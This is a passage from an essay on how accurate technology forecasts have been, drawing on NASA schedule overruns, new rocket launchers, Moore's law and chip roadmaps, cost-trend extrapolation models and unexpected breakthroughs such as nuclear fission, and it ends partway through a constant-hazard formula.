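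NASA's delays and cost overruns used to be larger. In GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2020), the average launch delay was 12 months and development costs were about 31% above their baselines. The improvement may be partly because NASA now seldom commits to immature technology. According to the 2024 edition, nine of the 11 projects with critical new technologies had brought them to technology readiness level 6 by the preliminary design review, which comes just before NASA sets a baseline. But the combined delay also falls whenever a very late project finishes and is no longer counted. In 2024 it fell from 20.9 years to 14.5, mainly because the count no longer included the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket and its ground systems, each four years late.

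NASA's baselines also allow a rough check of calibration. Since 2009, its policy has been to set them so that analysts see a 70% chance of meeting both the cost and the date. Four projects finished development during the 2026 audit. IMAP, a probe that studies particles from the Sun and interstellar space, launched three months early and under budget. A radar satellite built with India was more than two and a half years late, a quiet supersonic aircraft was more than three and a half years late, and Orion was three years late. If each project had an independent 70% chance of meeting its baseline, at least three of the four would miss about 8% of the time. Four projects are too few to prove that the baselines were overconfident, but these results don't suggest that they were cautious.

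### First flights of new launchers

The public often hears a launch date years before there is an official baseline, while engineers are still settling the design. These early dates are much less accurate than baseline dates. The table gives an early public date for six launchers and the year each first flew.

| Launcher | Early public date | First flight | Error | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
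| SLS (NASA) | In 2010: by the end of 2016 | November 2022 | +6 years | 100% |
| Falcon Heavy (SpaceX) | In 2011: 2013 | February 2018 | +5 years | 250% |
| Ariane 6 (Europe) | In 2014: 2020 | July 2024 | +4 years | 67% |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance) | In 2015: 2019 | January 2024 | +5 years | 125% |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | In 2016: by 2020 | January 2025 | +5 years | 125% |
| Starship (SpaceX) | In September 2019: orbit within six months | April 2023, destroyed after four minutes | +3 years | About 600% |

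The figures use calendar years, except for Starship's slippage, which is in months. All six were late, and none came close to a 30% success window. SLS is six years late here but four by GAO's count, because the figure here is measured from the 2016 date that Congress wrote into law, while GAO measures from a baseline that NASA adopted later.

These rockets slipped more than the readiness scale would suggest. The NASA programs at level 6, roughly the level of an unflown launcher, slipped by 20% on average. The launchers slipped by at least 67%, which is more typical of level 4 or 5. Part of the reason is that several of them depended on new engines, which can delay a rocket however mature its other parts are. Vulcan and New Glenn needed Blue Origin's BE-4, which was still in development when the companies announced their dates, and Starship needed SpaceX's new Raptor.

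The promised waits ranged from six months to six years, but the errors were all between three and six years. Actual development times were also fairly similar. The launchers took between seven and 12 years from formal announcement to first flight, counting Starship from 2016, when Elon Musk first presented the design. A forecaster who assumed nine years for every rocket would have missed by an average of 1.3 years, compared with 4.7 for the companies' published dates. This comparison is biased towards the nine-year rule, because nine was picked with hindsight and the starting points are debatable. SpaceX, for example, had talked about a heavy version of Falcon 9 since 2005. But the rule would probably have been more accurate even with a worse guess, since assuming eight or ten years would also have produced much smaller errors than the companies' dates.

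### The Space Shuttle

People forecast how often a rocket will fly and how much it will cost, as well as when it will first fly. When President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in 1972, NASA promised a reusable vehicle that would fly about once a week and make spaceflight cheap.

| | Promised in the early 1970s | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| First orbital flight | 1978 | April 1981 |
| Flights per year | About 50 | 4.5 on average, 9 in the best year |
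| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | About $56 million | About $1.2 billion |

The promised cost was $10.5 million in 1971 dollars. The achieved cost is Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly's 2011 estimate in *Nature*, which covers the years of operation but not the original development. NASA's figure left out some fixed costs, which explains some of the gap but cannot explain a factor of 20.

The Shuttle was about three years late on a six-year horizon, a slippage of 50%, which is less than for any of the six launchers above. But the forecast of its flight rate was too high by a factor of 11. Engineers knew enough to build a winged spacecraft that could survive re-entry within a decade, but they had no experience of preparing one to fly again. Technicians had to inspect thousands of heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the main engines between flights, and the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia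 in 2003 each stopped flights for more than two years. The low flight rate was also partly why the cost forecast failed. NASA had to pay for its launch sites and workforce however often the Shuttle flew, so fewer flights made each one more expensive.

The engineering path to building the Shuttle was known, but the path to flying it as routinely as an airliner was much less clear. A forecaster in 1972 who rated both as equally ready would have been overconfident about routine flights.

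### Why projects with a known path still slip

The planning fallacy could explain delays even if nobody had a reason to exaggerate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this name in 1979 to people's tendency to estimate how long a task will take by imagining the steps, while neglecting how long similar tasks have taken before. In an experiment published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, a slippage of about 64%. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days. They underestimated the time even though they had written plenty of essays and knew what the work involved.

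Kahneman and Tversky's proposed remedy is to start from the record of comparable projects, as the nine-year rule does for rockets. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made sceptical predictions about spaceflight on broadly similar grounds.

Rocket builders also have reasons to promise early dates. An early date helps a company win customers and an agency win money from Congress, and by the time the date passes, the customer or the government has usually spent too much to cancel. For SLS, Congress set the deadline about a year before NASA chose the rocket's design, so the date could hardly have been an engineering estimate. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, calls deliberate underestimates "strategic misrepresentation". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a builder believes its own date, but this makes little difference to someone deciding how far to trust it.

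*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on Flyvbjerg's collection of project outcomes, the largest there is. Of its more than 16,000 projects, only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power, 13% for wind power, 60% for aerospace, and 120% for nuclear power. Physicists have understood fission since the 1930s, so the gap between solar and nuclear can't be due to ignorance of the underlying principle. Flyvbjerg's explanation is that a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders learn from each one and mistakes cost little to fix. A nuclear plant is usually a single huge object that works only when nearly all of it is finished. Most rockets and spacecraft are closer to the nuclear plant. These overruns are in cost, and delays may not follow the same order, though long delays usually cost money.

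Rockets and spacecraft also arrive late because some problems appear only when engineers put the parts together. Barley, Bacskay and Newhouse point out in *Heritage and Advanced Technology Systems Engineering Lessons Learned from NASA Deep Space* that this happens even with proven equipment. A project team adopts a component because it worked on an earlier mission, then learns during development that it behaves differently in the new spacecraft or environment. In 2018, engineers testing the James Webb Space Telescope found that fasteners had come loose from the covers of its sunshield. Fixing this required no new principle, but the team had to stop and find out why it had happened.

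Such problems tend to appear late because no one can test the whole machine until it is built. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. The electric thrusters in one current NASA project need three and a half years of life testing, according to GAO, so a delay in starting the test delays the end of the project by the same amount. The lunar lander program has had trouble settling how its parts should connect to other vehicles, and its main demonstrations are more than a year behind.

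Budgets, staffing, customer requirements and regulations change while engineers develop rockets and spacecraft. The White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% for 2026, Congress largely refused, and the White House then proposed a 23% cut for 2027. NASA also lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of its workforce, and 25 of its 36 major projects reported effects. Dubos also cites export controls. After the US State Department took over licensing of space technology in 1999, about 48% of reviews took more than 60 days, compared with 17% under the Commerce Department. These changes have little to do with how well anyone understands rockets, and readiness levels do not include them.

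### What unproven technology adds

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a 1981 RAND Corporation study, is still one of the best attempts to separate the error that comes from the technology itself from the error due to psychology, incentives and politics, which can affect any large project. Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers examined 44 chemical and fuel plants in North America, many of them the first to use a particular process commercially. They compared successive cost estimates with the final cost, after adjusting for inflation, and looked for plant characteristics that predicted the errors.

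The share of a plant's cost that went on commercially unproven technology was one of the strongest predictors of error in its cost estimate. In the study's equation, each extra percentage point lowers the ratio of estimated to actual cost by about 0.003. A plant with no new technology and a ratio of 0.90 costs 11% more than estimated. If half of its cost were in unproven technology and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 0.75, and the plant would cost 33% more than estimated. Complexity, impurities in the process and poor project definition at the time of the estimate also made the errors larger.

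Merrow, Phillips and Myers also studied how well the plants worked once they opened. Each new process step reduced output in the second half of the first year by nearly 10% of design capacity. Plants that handled solids lost about another 18%, because solids clog and wear out equipment in ways that designers find hard to calculate. Similarly, the Shuttle flew only a few years late but performed far below its specification.

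The RAND study covers cost and output, so it does not directly show that new technology causes delay, and Katz and colleagues found no effect of technology maturity on cost growth in weapons. Still, the RAND study and the NASA data together suggest that technical novelty makes forecasts worse, and that considerable error from other causes would remain without it.

### Late, or never?

For rockets that eventually fly, the errors are limited. The six launchers were three to six years late, far less than the half-century error in the boldest fusion forecast. But the launcher table includes only rockets that flew. NASA's X-33, a prototype for a reusable spaceplane, was due to fly in 1999. Its composite fuel tank failed in a ground test that year, and NASA cancelled the project in 2001. NASA also abandoned the National Aero-Space Plane in the 1990s and the Ares I rocket after 2010. Cancelled projects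 like these have no final delay to include in an average.

The NASA studies have the same gap. El-Khoury and Kenley warn that their 19 technologies all reached at least level 6, so the data can't be used to estimate the risk of abandonment. The 28 programs studied by Dubos and colleagues all have a final duration, so they don't include any that were abandoned halfway.

In GAO's latest audit, only two of the 18 projects in development reported a delay, but NASA paused, stopped or cancelled eight of its 36 major projects over the same period. One of them was Mobile Launcher 2, a tower for a larger version of SLS. Its contractor was behind schedule, and GAO calculated that costs could exceed the baseline by more than $100 million. NASA halted construction before it reported any overrun, so the tower appears among the projects with no change from the previous year. The larger SLS had a projected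 overrun of $229 million for the year, but GAO will drop that overrun from its analysis because NASA has discontinued the rocket.

Resetting the baseline can also hide delay. In 2004 President George W. Bush called for a new crew vehicle to carry astronauts by 2014. Orion, which grew out of that plan, first carried astronauts in April 2026, 12 years late by the original date but only three by the baseline that GAO uses. In an early assessment, summarized in the National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, GAO warned that some projects had grown far more than the official figures showed, because those figures left out growth before the latest baseline.

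NASA stopped most of those eight projects because of changed plans, budgets or poor progress, not because anyone found them physically impossible. Engineers may revive the work later, but a date forecast fails whatever the reason for cancellation. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the chance that a project will be finished and the likely delay if it is. Suppose a new rocket has a 20% chance of being cancelled and, if it isn't, a 50% chance of flying within nine years. Its overall chance of flying within nine years is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and allowing more time can't raise its chance of ever flying above 80%.

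## Why did forecasts of semiconductor progress hold for so long?

The best-known success in technology forecasting is a prediction about computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted how quickly chips would become more complex. His forecast, revised once in 1975, stayed close to the truth for about half a century. Yet the chip industry badly misjudged when many of its machines and methods would be ready.

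### Moore's two forecasts

A chip is a piece of silicon that holds transistors, which act as tiny switches, and other components. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, until defects began to ruin too many chips. Components were then cheapest at about 50 per chip, and that number had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he based this forecast on a line through only five data points.

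Moore also argued that nothing essential was missing. Manufacturers could already make components small enough to fit 65,000 into a quarter of a square inch. He wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed" to raise the share of chips that worked. Armstrong and Sotala wanted everyone who makes a grind forecast to argue this.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had indeed doubled about every year. He split the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into a factor of about 20 from larger chips, about 32 from finer lines, and a remaining factor of about 100 from cleverer designs that wasted less of the surface. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but he thought cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two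 years by 1980.

Moore's revision shows the value of knowing what drives a trend. Ten more years of annual doubling would have multiplied complexity by about 1,000, compared with 32 for doubling every two years.

Actual transistor counts followed both forecasts closely. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, examined leading Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and found that transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in an early phase and every 25 months in a later one. The forecast doubling times were 12 and 24 months, so ten doublings in the early phase would take 20 months longer than the forecast ten years, and twenty in the later phase would take 20 months longer than forty years. Both errors are well inside a 30% window, although Moore forecast only ten years ahead in 1975.

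Other industry insiders made less accurate forecasts than Moore. Burg and Ausubel mention, for example, that Patrick Haggerty, Moore's counterpart at Texas Instruments, made a ten-year forecast of chip production in 1964 that proved far too low.

### A forecast that became a plan

Chipmakers buy machines and materials from many suppliers, who need to know years ahead what their customers will want. From 1992 the American industry told them through a shared roadmap. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas that November, with Moore as chair. Eleven working groups covered subjects such as packaging and lithography (printing circuit patterns with light). They revised a draft until their plans fitted together for each chip generation up to 2007. They also divided up the cost of processing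 a wafer (the silicon disc on which many chips are made at once), and gave lithography 35%.

In 1994 the organizers of this exercise assumed that Moore's law would hold, with chip complexity quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts objected, but they couldn't agree on a slower rate, so the assumption stayed. The working groups then asked what each generation of chips would need. The 1999 edition of the roadmap marked the unsolved problems in red, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*. Suppliers could see which solutions were missing and when the industry would need them.

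Companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the effort in the late 1990s, which led to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast looking up to 15 years ahead. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* says the roadmap was fully revised every second year until 2013.

Companies that share a target can help make it come true. In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, Flamm (2009) describes how SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, set out in 1992 to shorten the gap between generations from three years to two. The next generation then arrived a year before the date in the 1994 roadmap. Some people later called for a return to the slower pace, which would have been more profitable, but no company wanted to slow down while its rivals might not. Flamm, a former official who helped shape the policy, also partly credits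 tougher global competition. Coordination can't be the whole explanation, because Moore's law had held for 27 years before the first industry-wide roadmap.

The roadmaps were less accurate in detail than their reputation suggests. Spencer and Seidel reprint the 1992 forecasts for 2007, which can now be compared with what happened.

| | Forecast in 1992 for 2007 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature | 0.10 micrometers | Reached by about 2004 |
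| Largest memory chip | 16 gigabits | About 2 gigabits in 2007, and 16 about a decade later |
| Area of a memory chip | 1,000 square millimeters | Roughly a tenth of that |
| Wafer diameter | 200 to 400 millimeters | 300 millimeters |

Features shrank faster than the working groups expected, but memory chips held far less data than forecast, mainly because the groups expected chips to become much larger and manufacturers found it cheaper to keep them small. A forecast could therefore be right about density and still overstate a chip's capacity by a factor of eight.

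The last ITRS, published in 2016, predicted that shrinking transistors would stop being economical in 2021, according to HPCwire, but maintained that Moore's law would continue. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still introduced denser generations in 2022 and 2025. A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), puts more emphasis on building upward. Paolo Gargini, who chaired both roadmaps, writes that the IRDS team expects three-dimensional designs to extend Moore's law from 2025 to 2040. That may well happen, but the law was originally about the number of components on a flat chip that minimizes the cost of each component, and it can hold for a very long time if people keep changing what it means.

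### Missed dates in the same industry

Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, had risen exponentially for decades by 2001. The ITRS tables from that year, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, show a forecast rise from 1,684 megahertz in 2001 to 6,739 in 2007. Intel's leading desktop chips ran at about 3,000 megahertz in 2007. Its fastest chip of 2024 peaked at 6,200, still below the forecast for 2007.

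The main obstacle was power. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. That stopped being true in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank. By then, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), chips used so much power that raising the clock speed further made little economic sense. Transistor counts kept growing, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

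Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was late by a margin more typical of fusion. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns, and by the early 2000s the most advanced machines used a wavelength of 193 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometers, but air and glass absorb it, so the machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Researchers in Japan projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by the Dutch equipment maker ASML. The first commercial electronics made with EUV came out in 2019, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

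| Forecast | Target | Error against 2019 | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development program, 1997 | Production machines by 2005 | +14 years | 175% |
| Intel, 2004 | High-volume manufacturing in 2009 | +10 years | 200% |
| Levinson, 2009 | Manufacturing as early as 2013 | +6 years | 150% |

The first target comes from SPIE, a professional society for optics, the second from *Intel claims lithography milestones* (2004), and the third from *Extreme ultraviolet lithography's path to manufacturing*, by Levinson (2009). The table slightly overstates the delays, because usable machines existed before 2019 and Levinson gave only an earliest date. Still, the slippages are similar to the National Ignition Facility's 200%. When Intel announced its target, it had just installed the first commercial EUV machine and believed the technology was leaving the research stage.

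The light source caused much of the trouble. Less than 1% of the light entering the machine's optics reached the wafer, so the source had to be extremely bright. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013) quotes SEMATECH's director of lithography as saying that the source had proved much harder than expected. Some observers gave up on EUV, including a writer at SemiWiki, an industry website, who declared, "It's not happening". That prediction also turned out to be wrong.

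Other techniques never reached mass production. The 2001 roadmap projected that manufacturers would adopt light with a wavelength of 157 nanometers before EUV, but they never did. The 1992 roadmap had listed 400-millimeter wafers as an option from 1998. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC settled on 450 millimeters instead and aimed for pilot production by 2012. Such a wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimeter one, but equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine for a few customers. ASML suspended its work in 2013, the joint program ended a few years later, and factories still use 300-millimeter wafers.

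Individual companies also fell behind. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometer process in about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. One cause was its attempt to print very fine patterns by exposing each layer repeatedly with 193-nanometer light. TSMC brought a process of similar density to market in 2018, so the delay hurt Intel much more than it slowed the industry's overall progress.

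Moore's law survived these failures because it did not depend on any one technique. While they waited for EUV, manufacturers sharpened the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and they exposed some layers more than once. In the early 2000s Intel planned to begin its 32-nanometer generation in 2009 using EUV, and it began production that year without it.

Suppose five techniques could each deliver the next improvement, and each has a 40% chance of being ready in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A forecaster can then be confident about the improvement without being confident in any particular technique. Real techniques share suppliers and budgets, so the true probability would be lower.

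Progress was also much less smooth than the usual straight line suggests. Burg and Ausubel measured transistors per unit area, which removes the effect of larger chips, and found six waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes long exponential trends as a series of S-shaped curves, in which a new technique takes over as an old one reaches its limits. The long-run trend is therefore a poor guide to progress over the next two or three years.

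### How far can a forecaster extend a trend?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect when a forecaster extends a cost trend. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost is an average change plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is the shock, which has a standard deviation of K. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. After a bad year, costs are expected to drift from their new level rather than return to a fixed trend line, so the shocks add up.

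To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and apply the average change over the past m years. The variance of the error in the logarithm is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift, which affects every year of the forecast. This term grows with the square of the horizon and is largest when the record is short. For a 20-year forecast, the bracket equals 100 if the record contains five yearly changes and about 32 if it contains 33, so the standard deviation falls from 10K to 5.7K.

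Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The drift was −0.10, K was 0.15 and the record contained 33 yearly changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the formula gives

central forecast = 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

standard deviation = 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76

Two standard deviations are 1.52 on the logarithmic scale, which means multiplying or dividing the cost by about 4.6. The 95% band therefore runs from 3 cents to 69 cents.

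That band is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means standing at a point in the past, forecasting from the earlier data alone and comparing the result with what happened. They used only five yearly changes at a time and made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. The explanation they settled on is that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years follow bad. They allowed for this by carrying a fraction θ of each shock into the next year, which changes the variance to

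K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation of the 2030 solar panel forecast rises from 0.76 to 1.03, and the band widens to between 2 cents and $1.18 a watt. Panels have about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. So far, prices have fallen much faster than the central forecast. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, which is inside the band but already below the central figure for 2030.

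The hindcasts are good evidence of how errors grow but weaker evidence of their size. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the observed errors. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which would make the bands too narrow. Beyond 11 years, the forecasts also showed some sign of bias, with progress slightly slower than predicted.

Their estimates help explain why chips seemed so predictable. Transistor costs were noisier than solar panel costs, with a K of 0.24, but they fell five times as fast, with a drift of −0.50, which halves the cost every 17 months. At that rate, even a large error in the forecast cost amounts to a small error in the date. Dividing the error in the logarithm of cost by the yearly drift converts it to an error in time. Using the simpler formula and the full record for each technology, the error in a ten-year forecast has a standard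 deviation of 1.7 years for transistors and 5.4 years for solar panels.

### Rival laws and expert opinion

Moore's law relates cost to time. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had already proposed a rule relating cost to experience, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and beer. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining time and experience fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

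The two leading laws performed alike because production also tended to grow exponentially. If total output doubles every three years, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law made a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two laws therefore doesn't independently confirm a forecast.

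The difference matters to a government because subsidizing production makes a technology cheaper sooner if Wright's law describes the cause, while waiting is enough if Moore's law does. Past data can barely distinguish the two. Forecasters who choose Wright's law must also predict production and decide whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* shows that different reasonable choices lead to substantially different forecasts for the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, even at the same learning rate.

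Simple trends have nevertheless done better than experts. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Models based on Moore's and Wright's laws gave ranges that contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. For 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

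Both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology, whereas forecasts for fusion and rocketry usually overestimate it. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. But some energy forecasts have been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite American forecasts of nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

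Experts may be more useful for judging a technology's design than for predicting its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much the technology had to be customized for each customer. They then matched the answers to the learning rates of similar technologies. For wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

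### Trends that look reliable afterwards

Choosing trends with hindsight makes trend forecasting look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They made this choice using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their results therefore show how well one can extrapolate the costs of technologies that did get cheaper. Their database also includes only products with a price, so it could not include fusion power.

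Clock speed illustrates the same problem. In 2001 it had a long record of exponential growth, much like transistor counts. People remember Moore's law because the transistor trend continued, and few now mention extrapolating clock speed as a forecasting method.

Trends can also end with little warning, as they did for clock speed and, around 2000, for fusion plasmas. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge such breaks, but reply that their data contain several, so the measured errors already include them. This is a fair answer for someone forecasting dozens of technologies, since a few breaks will average out. It is a weaker answer for someone who cares about a single technology, because a break in that trend would affect their forecast in full.

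A narrower objection is that progress may not follow a random walk, in which a shock shifts all later values. *Is technological progress a random walk?* (Howell, Berleant and colleagues, 2021) examined how long spacecraft sent to other worlds had kept working, using missions since 1959. It found that lifespans tended to return to a steady upward trend, and suggested that space exploration might differ because it is mostly not commercial.

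Space technology may still be predictable, since the steady trend produced narrower forecast bands than a random walk. The evidence is fairly thin, because the key statistical test only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.047) and lifespan depends on budgets and mission plans as well as engineering. In earlier work, a simple fitted line predicted lifespans longer than the history of spaceflight.

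### What a dependable trend seems to need

The cases suggest some conditions for a dependable trend, although nobody appears to have tested them on technologies chosen in advance. The first is a quantity that people can measure the same way for decades, such as cost per watt or transistors per chip. Such a trend is little help in predicting when a particular use will arrive. Moore's 1965 article mentioned home computers and portable communication devices, but his curve gave no date for either.

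Having many techniques that can replace one another also helps forecasts hold. Chipmakers could do without 157-nanometer light and 450-millimeter wafers because they had other ways to make chips cheaper. A fusion plant has no comparable substitute for a working reactor wall.

Finally, progress continues only if somebody keeps paying for it, and no single country would pay for a larger tokamak. Each generation of chips earned money that helped pay for the next, and Spencer and Seidel report that the industry grew by more than 15% a year for several decades. But costs grew too. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while sales growing at 15% a year take about five years to double.

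Factories therefore became more expensive relative to the industry's income, and many companies stopped building the most advanced ones. By the 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still competed to make the most advanced logic chips, and all three bought their EUV machines from ASML, the only supplier. In the 2000s the industry could abandon a whole generation of lithography and stay on schedule, but if something goes wrong now, it has far fewer alternatives.

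## Can anyone forecast a breakthrough that nobody knows how to make?

Chipmakers could abandon one method of printing circuits and stay on schedule because they knew of others that might work. Forecasters of a breakthrough can't rely on known alternatives, since at least one of the ideas it requires doesn't exist yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this makes some forecasts logically impossible. Other writers have tried to avoid the problem by estimating how often breakthroughs happen, without predicting what they will contain.

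### Popper's argument

Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacked the belief that history follows laws. He wrote that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know later, so nobody can predict the course of history. To predict a discovery in full, a person would have to state it, and anyone who can state and justify a discovery has already made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later imagined a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. A friend asks what a wheel is, and by the time the man has described the rim, the spokes and the hub, he has invented it.

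Popper's argument is sound, but it covers only the content of a future idea, which forecasters often don't need to know. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs". He foresaw what such a discovery would do without knowing how a chain reaction worked. Similarly, a patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what the inventions will be. Popper himself accepted that other kinds of social prediction were possible, such as an economist's prediction of what will follow under stated conditions.

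The usual way to make a schedule is to list the remaining steps and estimate how long each will take. This method fails when nobody knows how to do one of the steps, because that step might take an afternoon or a century.

### Fission and flight

In the most famous case, the key idea came about a day after a leading expert dismissed the breakthrough. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was irritated by it. By his own account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a London street. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself. Szilard didn't know which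 element would behave this way, and chemists in Berlin found the answer, uranium, only in December 1938.

Even then, leading physicists had doubts. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi, a colleague, asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10%. Fermi led the team that produced the first chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942.

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903, 48 years earlier than he had predicted.

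In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used these stories to warn against relying on experts who say that a technology is impossible or very distant. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used them to argue that a breakthrough can look decades away even to the people about to make it, so nobody should expect a clear warning before AGI.

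Michael Aird, a researcher, replied in 2020 that the stories are weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky implied. Rutherford may not have meant what he said, perhaps because he wanted to discourage interest in a dangerous subject, and his remark helped provoke the discovery that refuted it. Fermi's "remote possibility" meant 10%, which may have been well calibrated even though the phrase sounds dismissive. Wright made his remark privately, and only once in years of work, and the evidence for it is his own recollection. Ord and Yudkowsky also took a handful of cases from the whole history of technology, and people remember such cases because they are striking. Aird claimed only that the cases are weak evidence of how accurate technology forecasts usually are.

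Other readers replied that if a dismissive forecast can provoke someone into proving it wrong, that is one more reason not to trust dismissive forecasts. One reader also defended using small, selected samples. If history contains only about 100 inventions as important as flight and nuclear weapons, the reader argued, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such inventions are surprises.

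Aird is right that cases chosen because the forecasts were wrong can't show how often forecasts are wrong in general. But Ord only needs to show that a great scientist can confidently call something impossible and be wrong. One good example is enough for that, and Rutherford's is fairly good even after Aird's caveats.

The details help explain the mistakes. Rutherford was discussing the bombardment of atoms with particles such as protons, and he was right that this uses far more energy than it releases. Szilard's idea needed neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before in Rutherford's laboratory. Wright was discouraged because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than published data predicted. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift themselves. In both cases a solution was near, but the forecaster could not have known that.

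Forecasters of other breakthroughs have made the opposite mistake and expected them too soon, as Bhabha did with fusion. When the necessary ideas are missing, forecasts can be far too early or far too late, so a forecaster can't correct them by simply adding or subtracting years.

### A constant chance each year

Someone who can't say what an idea will be can still ask how long similar ideas have taken. The simplest model gives the event the same chance of happening every year, known as a constant hazard rate. If that chance is h, then

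chance of success within t years = 1 − (1 − h)^t

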